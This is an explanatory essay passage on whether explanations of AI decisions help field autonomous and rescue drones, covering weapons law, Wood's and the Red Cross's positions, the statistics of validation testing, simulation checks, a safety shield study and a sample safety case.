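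The law of war also imposes a duty on states rather than manufacturers. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Reviewers can't determine this without a good idea of how the weapon will behave, although the article does not mention explainability.

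No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under a UN weapons convention. In November 2023 they asked a group of experts to work out elements of an agreement, leaving open whether it would be legally binding, and in November 2026 they agreed to start drafting rules. The talks have not yet created any requirement for explainability.

### Wood's case against relying on explanations

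The philosopher Nathan Wood doubts that explanations deserve such a prominent place in military policy. In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), he argues that explanations mainly help the engineers who design and repair a system, and are much less useful to the soldiers who use it.

Wood first points out that many autonomous weapons contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar signals, and a ship's close-in defense gun reacts mainly to the speed and heading of an incoming object. Users need to know when these weapons work and when they don't, which they can learn in training without studying the software. The war in Ukraine somewhat supports Wood's point, since AI-enhanced drones were a tiny share of the country's production in 2024.

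Wood also claims that most military AI is already simple enough to be transparent, and that opaque AI is often used where mistakes about targets are unlikely, such as close combat between fighter jets. The first claim looks doubtful for today's drones, because even a small object detector is a neural network that nobody can interpret, and it may be the part that classifies a shape as a truck or a missile launcher.

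Wood writes that explanations "hold zero value during deployments" of weapons that are truly opaque and operate without supervision, because nobody is there to read them. Explaining every possible decision in advance would not help much either, because a drone might meet a target from any angle, in any light or weather. A list of explanations would be either too long to use or incomplete.

When a person does supervise the weapon, Wood sees several ways for explanations to do harm:

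- They can mislead. Wood cites Cynthia Rudin's example of two similar heat maps of the same dog, one explaining why it was a husky and the other why it was a flute.
- They can take too long to read in combat, or leave out the factor that matters.
- They can convince commanders that anyone can run the system, or that someone trained on one system can easily switch to another.
- They can become a box to tick, so that a weapon counts as responsible because it produces explanations, even if nobody can predict what it will do.

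Wood would rather treat the soldier like the handler of a military dog. A good handler can't read the dog's mind but knows when it is likely to misbehave. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by a pet dog named Buddy, including one that means Buddy knows food is nearby and is trying to find it. A stranger told that this kind is "faster and more frantic" would still need to know what sniffing to compare it with.

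In a more serious example, the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Wood attributes this to overconfidence, a poor interface and bad cooperation between units. Wood thinks explaining how the ship's combat system worked would not have addressed those failures.

Wood's argument depends on the generous assumptions that armed forces act in good faith, set their weapons to risk missing targets rather than hitting the wrong ones, and do not let the weapons learn during a mission. A force that did not meet these conditions would need closer outside scrutiny, even if its soldiers knew the weapon well.

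### The Red Cross and the limits of familiarity

The International Committee of the Red Cross focuses on the people a weapon might harm. Its 2021 position recommends that governments ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends effective human supervision and limits on targets, on the duration and area of use, and on the situations in which forces use them. These recommendations are not binding.

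The Red Cross and Wood disagree less than they seem to. Both hold that users must be able to predict what a weapon will do, but they differ over whether users can learn to predict it well enough through experience alone. The Red Cross also wants people to be able to explain a weapon's effects, which doesn't necessarily require a message on a soldier's screen for every decision.

A handler's experience with a system is a less reliable guide when conditions change. Some radar classifiers in earlier studies relied more on the ground around a vehicle than on the vehicle itself. A handler who had practiced with one at a single site could have found it very dependable and had no warning that it might fail elsewhere. Measuring how much the vehicle and the ground each contribute to the classifier's score provides that warning. Wood would reasonably reply that this explanation is for the engineer,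 but it helps the commander only if the engineer turns it into an instruction, such as not to use the classifier on unfamiliar ground.

The comparison with dogs is also imperfect. A handler works with one dog for years, whereas an explosive drone flies once, its operator may have had only half an hour of training, and a software update can change a whole fleet overnight. But identical drones running the same software behave alike, so operators can pool their experience in a way that dog handlers cannot.

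Experiments with operators give both sides some support. Participants who commanded a mixed team of vehicles chose better plans when the software showed its reasons, but the experiment with analysts who used the chatbot also justifies Wood's worry about misplaced confidence.

### When the radio link fails

A lost radio link is a good test of both positions because the operator can no longer intervene mid-mission. Suppose jamming cuts the link to an armed drone that needs an operator's approval for each attack.

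Wood is right about the outage itself, because if the drone judges that a vehicle is probably a launcher from its long trailer, nobody can read that reason. EASA's table leads to the same result for a civilian drone, which in effect drops from level 3A to 3B when its link fails. The outcome then depends on the behavior that engineers and commanders set beforehand, such as returning home, circling or carrying on.

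Under the original 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not respond to lost communications by selecting and attacking targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. The rule is clear, but whether a drone obeys it can depend on its neural network, which nobody can read. Suppose the operator selects a truck, the link fails, and the truck disappears behind a barn. When a similar truck comes out, the network has to determine whether it is the same one. If the network is wrong, the drone could attack a truck the operator never selected.

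The Red Cross has the stronger case before launch, when the commander has to foresee what the drone might do while nobody can stop it. The limits on time and area make this much easier. At 25 meters per second, a drone can travel 15 kilometers in ten minutes, so it can reach any point in an area of about 700 square kilometers. If it must break off the attack after two minutes, it can travel only 3 kilometers, and the area shrinks to about 28 square kilometers. A commander might realistically check an area of that size for civilian trucks.

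Handlers also probably have the least experience with how a drone behaves after it loses its link, because they learn mostly by watching, and the video stops when the link does. Crews could gain some of this experience by cutting the link on purpose in training and replaying the drone's log afterwards. They could use the engineers' explanations to choose which conditions to practice in.

Explanations become useful again once the link returns. The drone may request permission to attack a vehicle it detected during the outage, and the operator will have seen none of what led to the request. A recommendation and a confidence score would not be enough to judge the request. The operator would need stored images from before and after the drone lost sight of the vehicle, the time and place of each detection, and enough time to refuse.

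## What validation would justify trust in a safety-critical mission

Whatever the rules require, someone has to decide how many successful flights are enough to trust a drone near people. Suppose a drone fails at an average rate of *λ* times per hour. The chance that it flies *T* hours without failing is *e* to the power −*λT*. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *λ*, the test has to be so long that a drone failing at rate *λ* would get through it only 5% of the time:

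$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad T=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3}{\lambda}$$

For a rate of one failure per million hours, that means about three million hours without a failure. A fleet of 100 drones, each flying ten hours a day, would need a little over eight years to reach that total. A single failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

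The same reasoning works for counting flights. If each flight fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. Setting this to 0.05 for ten flights gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/10}\approx 0.26$$

Ten successful flights rule out only failure rates above about 26%. The racing drone *SkyDreamer* made 15 flights on small tracks without a crash, which rules out a crash rate above 18% per flight.

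The required failure rate depends on where the drone flies. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) sets a target of fewer than one death per million flight hours among uninvolved people on the ground. If one crash in 100 over empty woodland killed someone, a drone that crashed once every 10,000 hours would be at the limit. Demonstrating that rate takes about 30,000 hours, or one month for the fleet of 100.

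Testing alone can't show that a system meets stricter targets. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods would take exorbitant amounts of testing. Littlewood found in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified. A large manufacturer can eventually collect data from millions of flight hours. DroneXL's *DCRO* (2025) reports that DJI had data from 5.4 million hours for two of its products. But those hours accumulate after people have started relying on the drones, and they count as evidence only if the manufacturer learns of every failure.

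### What the arithmetic assumes

The calculation assumes that flights are independent, but often they aren't. Ten flights on one calm afternoon share the same light, wind and battery temperature. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) accounts for this by adding a second unknown, the probability that a flight fails when the previous one failed. If that probability is 80%, failures cluster and long streaks of successful flights are more common. Ten successes then rule out only failure rates above about 53%, twice the figure for independent flights.

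The software also has to stay the same. Retraining a network can change its behavior in situations that nobody meant to change, so hours flown with the old version may be weak evidence of how the new one will behave. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that reusing such data for learned components is probably infeasible because the models lack explainability. An explanation method that reliably showed which decisions an update had changed would avoid many repeat test flights, but the methods tested so far are not reliable enough.

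The test conditions have to match the mission. Three million flight hours over flat farmland in summer would not show how often a drone fails in a mountain rescue in November.

Other evidence can shorten the test if it is strong enough. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from what an assessor believed before the test and makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that belief. Suppose the assessor is already 90% sure that the drone fails less than once per ten million hours. The pessimistic assumption is that the drone otherwise fails just over once per million hours. Before the test, the odds in the drone's favor are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Failure-free flying raises the odds by a factor of *e* to the power (10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁷)*T*, so

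$$T=\frac{\ln(19/9)}{10^{-6}-10^{-7}}\approx 830{,}000\ \text{hours}$$

This is just over a quarter of the original three million hours. But an assessor who is only 50% sure would need almost 3.3 million hours, so a weak prior belief does not reduce the hours needed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) makes the same point about very demanding targets, where the earlier evidence has to support very strong beliefs.

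### Simulating the hard cases

Simulation can take over part of the testing, starting with finding the limits of the operational domain. *A Requirements-Driven Platform for Validating Field Operations of Small Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles* (Agrawal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents DRV, a test platform built for this purpose. Drawing on public accident reports and research papers, it sorts the causes of drone accidents into six groups: terrain and location, satellite positioning, radio links, weather and light, human operators, and faulty hardware. This list is a good starting point for describing the domain because it is based on actual failures.

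In DRV, a developer chooses the place, the weather and the drones, and sets rules for the flight, such as a minimum distance between drones. The platform then repeats the flight in steadily worse conditions and reports which rules the drones broke and where.

Agrawal and colleagues used DRV to prepare for a search-and-rescue demonstration with a fire department at a crowded beach in August 2022. Four drones had to look for a lost child without entering a no-fly zone, landing in the water, or drifting more than 10% in a 23 mph wind. The simulated flight passed in wind of about 23 mph but failed at 30 mph, when the drone blew into the lake. In a second case, DRV correctly flagged a flight that crossed a temporary no-fly zone at an airbase.

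The researchers deliberately included tests they expected to fail, so these results show that DRV reports violations but do not show that it can find unexpected ones. The prototype could not yet simulate failures of satellite positioning, radio links or hardware. Five software engineers tried the platform and mostly found it easy to use. One asked for explanations of why a drone had left its path, which DRV's report did not provide.

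Testing mainly the hard cases is efficient, but it distorts the failure rate. To correct this, engineers weight the failure rate *λ* in each condition *i* by the share *q* of real missions that take place in it:

$$p=\sum_i q_i\lambda_i$$

For a search drone, the numbers might be:

| Condition | Share of missions | Failures in simulation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 80% | 0.1% | 0.08% |
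| Dusk | 15% | 1% | 0.15% |
| Dusk with rain | 5% | 10% | 0.50% |

The weighted rate is 0.73%, whereas a test with equal numbers of flights in each condition would show 3.7%. Stopping flights in rain at dusk would help most, lowering the rate over the remaining missions to about 0.24%.

### Checking the simulator against real flights

These figures are reliable only if the simulator is accurate. Agrawal and colleagues assume that its physics match a real drone's and acknowledge that some faults will go undetected if they don't. A crew could check this by flying the real drone over an empty field in winds of 10, 15 and 20 mph and comparing its drift with the simulator's prediction. If the drone drifts six meters where the simulator predicted four, the crew should report the difference and set a lower wind limit.

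*RoboFACTS* (Lorite-Mora, 2026) cites an earlier study of robot navigation in which results in simulation and on a real robot had a correlation of only 0.18. The correlation rose to 0.84 after researchers tuned the simulator's settings. An engineer who ranked several policies with the untuned simulator could easily have chosen a bad one.

Real trials need checking too. In Lorite-Mora's laboratory, a drone sat on the ground for an entire 48-second recording because someone had not released its emergency stop. RoboFACTS checks the equipment before each trial and the recording afterwards, and counts only the trials that pass. In one experiment, counting every trial would have raised the average position error from 71 to 76 millimeters.

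RoboFACTS also lists every condition that has evidence only from simulation. Lighting remained on the list because, although the researchers could easily change it in the simulator, the real camera adjusted its exposure automatically, so images with the lights on and off had almost the same brightness. When they set a fixed exposure, the camera stream stalled, and no real lighting trial counted. A safety case for a drone that searches at dusk should include such a list, since lighting is one of the conditions most likely to make its detector fail.

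The most important mismatch is a run that succeeds in simulation and fails in reality. If engineers repeat 30 simulated successes with the real drone and all 30 succeed again, the same arithmetic as before shows that up to 9.5% of simulated successes could still fail in reality. A million simulated hours therefore cannot replace a million flown hours, however realistic the images look. Simulation is much better at finding conditions in which the drone fails, because engineers can confirm or dismiss each of those failures with a few real tests.

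Bolck, Vollenweider and colleagues argue in *LINA’s testing infrastructure enables AI to take-off in unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs)* that large test sites should supply this kind of evidence, and they describe one in Switzerland. They point out that a drone that avoids aircraft broadcasting their positions may not avoid paragliders, birds or hobby drones, which broadcast nothing. A mountain rescue drone would regularly encounter traffic that doesn't broadcast.

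### Estimating a ground robot's classification errors

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply the same weighted sum to the images a vehicle sees. They divide the possible images into regions small enough that every image in a region should get the same label. For each region, they estimate how often the vehicle will meet such images and what share of slightly altered versions the network misclassifies. The sum is the probability that the network misclassifies the next image.

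The weighting matters because errors may be concentrated in regions where inputs are common. In an example with two input numbers, the error probability was 0.30% when every region counted equally and 0.49% when the researchers weighted regions by how often their inputs occur in use. For real images, there are far too many regions to check, so the researchers compress each image into a short code, estimate which codes are common, and test a random sample of regions.

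Dong and colleagues extended their study to a Jackal ground robot that had to recognize five kinds of traffic sign. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the network also learns from images with small disturbances chosen to fool it. Adversarial training had lowered the estimated error probability on two standard image collections, but on the Jackal it reduced the detector's average precision on test images from 0.99 to 0.80, and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. They take this as a warning that training a network to resist disturbances can make it less reliable overall.

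This is more informative than a plain accuracy score, but it depends on the strong assumption that the collected images represent those the robot will encounter in use. The estimate also covers only the label, not whether the detector located the sign correctly or in time. Because a misclassified image may not cause an accident, Dong and colleagues use a fault tree, a diagram that traces how a wrong label could lead to a bad path and then to a collision. With a probability at each branch, engineers can work out how reliable the detector has to be.

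### A safety shield in a simulated forest

A runtime monitor reduces the burden in another way, by limiting what the learned policy can do. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, tested such a monitor, which the paper calls a shield, on a simulated drone that flies between waypoints in a forest. The shield contains no learned parts and works as follows:

1. It stores the points that the depth camera measures and remembers them for 15 seconds, so a tree still counts after it has left the camera's view.
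2. Whenever the policy commands a velocity, the shield limits the speed toward each nearby point but allows the drone to slide past it.
3. It limits horizontal speed to 0.7 m/s in directions the camera can't see, except when the drone is retracing its own path.
4. If the drone gets within 45 centimeters of a remembered point, the shield backs it up along the path it came by, turns it toward the next waypoint and then returns control to the policy.

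The speed limit in step 2 depends on *h*, the distance to the point minus a safety radius of 55 centimeters:

$$v\le\min\bigl(1.5\,h,\ \sqrt{6h}\bigr)$$

The drone may approach at up to 1.5 m/s with one meter to spare, and at up to 0.3 m/s with 20 centimeters to spare. If it obeys this limit exactly, the distance to spare, *h*, is still at least *e*^(−1.5*t*) times its starting value after *t* seconds, so it never reaches zero. Lee proves this for a single motionless point.

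The proof does not hold for the whole forest. The simulated drone took 0.24 seconds to begin responding to a command and then changed speed gradually. Slowing down for one tree can conflict with avoiding another, and the shield cannot avoid a branch that the camera never detected. Lee therefore states that the shield has no safety guarantee.

It nevertheless helped a great deal. The table shows how 180 missions ended for the most successful of six policies:

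| Outcome | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the last waypoint | 21.1% | 52.2% |
| Crashed | 72.2% | 22.2% |
| Ran out of time | 2.8% | 23.3% |

The other five policies improved by similar amounts. Lee had revised the shield after watching it on 36 of these missions, but the success rate on the remaining 144 was almost the same, 52.1%. The forests had no wind or moving obstacles, and the drone averaged only about 1.2 m/s.

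A drone that crashes on more than a fifth of its missions is still far from safe enough to fly above a search team. The missions that ran out of time matter too, because a rescue drone that stops early leaves ground unsearched. The shield also caused some failures. Eight missions crashed only when it was switched on, and in a trial of 36 missions, it was steering during seven of the nine crashes. A monitor therefore needs separate verification, even when its code is simple.

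Multiplying failure rates can also understate the risk of a collision, because it assumes the failures are independent. If a policy steers at an obstacle once in 100 hours and the monitor misses one such case in 1,000, multiplying gives one collision in 100,000 hours. But in Lee's design both use the same camera, so if sunlight hides a thin cable from the depth sensor, the policy and the monitor fail together.

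Lee's system also had a learned alarm, which compared five predictions by the network and stopped the drone when they disagreed too much. The alarm was not active in the last second before any of the 27 crashes that Lee traced in runs without the shield. An operator watching a display of the network's uncertainty would probably have had no warning.

### A safety case for a search-and-rescue drone

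Suppose a rescue service wants a drone to search wooded hills for a missing hiker. The stated domain is daylight, dry weather, winds up to 15 mph, and areas without roads or crowds. The drone could do harm by hitting someone, but also by flying over the hiker without detecting them, so that the team crosses the area off its map. Dong and colleagues offer a template for arguing that a learned component is safe, but they leave its claim about interpretability undeveloped. A short safety case for this drone might look like this:

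| Claim | Main evidence | Can an explanation count as evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| The domain excludes conditions in which the drone is known to fail | Simulated flights up to and beyond the limits, with real flights to check them | Yes, if it reveals a condition that tests then confirm |
| Engineers have found and repaired the serious faults | Test failures, repairs and repeated tests | Yes, as a lead to a fault |
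| The drone rarely hits anyone within the domain | Failures per hour in real flights, and tests of the monitor | No |
| The team knows how often the detector misses people | Detection rates for people placed in similar woods | No |
| Investigators can find the cause of an accident | Complete logs, and a rehearsal with a staged fault | Yes, if they can rerun the recorded decision |

Lee's study has a good example of an explanation finding a fault, in a policy that had learned by copying an expert pilot program. On recorded flights the policy's commands were off by only 0.02 m/s, yet it failed all 60 of its missions. Lee then replaced one input at a time with the same input from another moment. Replacing the drone's previous command changed the new command by 0.85 m/s, while replacing the camera image or the goal changed it by only 0.01 m/s. The policy was mostly repeating its last command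 and hardly using the camera. The low error on recorded flights had hidden this because an expert's commands change very little from one moment to the next.

Identifying the cause did not make the first repair work. When Lee removed the previous command from the inputs, the policy copied the drone's measured speed instead. The safety case should therefore cite tests run after a repair rather than the explanation that suggested it.

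Explanations can similarly help set the limits of the domain. If heat maps suggest that the detector reacts to glare, engineers can measure the sun angle at which errors begin and forbid flights when the sun is below that angle.

No explanation can supply the failure rate. A thousand correct accounts of how a drone avoided a tree do not show how often it will hit one. Engineers can trust a bridge without driving a million trucks across it because their understanding of it produces numbers, such as the load at which a beam breaks. A proof about a readable planner can do something similar for the planner's part of the work. A heat map or a written reason does not, so it gives an assessor no good grounds for being 90% sure of anything before the test flights begin.

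The claim about missed people needs the same caution. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani darkened search-and-rescue images, detectors found nobody at the strongest setting. A search map should therefore label an area "flown over, about 60% of people detected in this kind of forest" rather than "clear", and the percentage should come from tests in that kind of forest.

### Acceptance tests for the explanation

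If the operator will see explanations during the search, the explanation software needs its own tests, and the rescue service should set the pass marks beforehand.

To test faithfulness, engineers should draw decisions at random from real missions within the domain and rerun each one twice with an edited version of the recorded image. Removing the stated cause should change the decision, and removing something else of the same size should not. If all 59 randomly chosen explanations pass, they can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of such explanations would pass, because 0.95 to the power 59 is just under 0.05. This test therefore needs relatively few trials, although the same arithmetic makes a very low crash rate impossible to demonstrate. Engineers should draw a separate sample from decisions where the drone was wrong, since an explanation that works only for correct decisions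 would fail the operator when it matters most. They have to repeat the test on both samples after any update to the network.

Tests should measure delay from the camera image to the finished message on the operator's screen, with the drone's other software running. Lee's timings, for example, come from a cloud computer, not the small one meant for the drone. The acceptable delay depends on the mission. Suppose a drone flying at 8 m/s detects a cable 40 meters ahead and can brake at 3 m/s². Braking takes 8²/(2 × 3), or about 10.7 meters, which leaves 29.3 meters, or 3.7 seconds, before it must start braking. If the operator needs two seconds to read the explanation and one to respond, it has to arrive within 0.7 seconds. The slowest messages matter more than the average, so the requirement might be that 99 out of 100 arrive in time.

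The last test is whether explanations help operators make better decisions when the system is wrong. Participants should be rescue crew members working at the pace of a real search, and half should see no explanations. The test should include false detections and missed people, some with high stated confidence, because explanations have already led people to give up correct doubts. The main measures are how often each group accepts wrong outputs and how often it rejects right ones. The test needs about 97 independent judgements per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong acceptances from 60% to 40%. Several judgements by the same person are not fully independent, so 19 people per group, as in the drone intrusion study, may be too few.

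Simulated video would make such tests cheaper, but researchers first have to show that people respond to it as they do to real video. Rezaei Khavas, Meriaux and colleagues (2023), in *Validating Drone Trust Testing in Navigation Deviation Cases in Simulation*, proposed testing this with 16 real and simulated videos of two drones that stay on course, stray slightly, stray badly or hit a wall. They planned to treat the two kinds of video as equivalent if trust did not differ significantly between them, but a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. They should instead decide in advance how large a difference would matter and show that the true one is smaller. They also planned to ask viewers how much they trusted the drone, whereas a rescue service needs to know whether the operator would have stopped it.

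If an explanation is faithful and prompt but leads operators to accept more wrong detections, the crew should fly without it.
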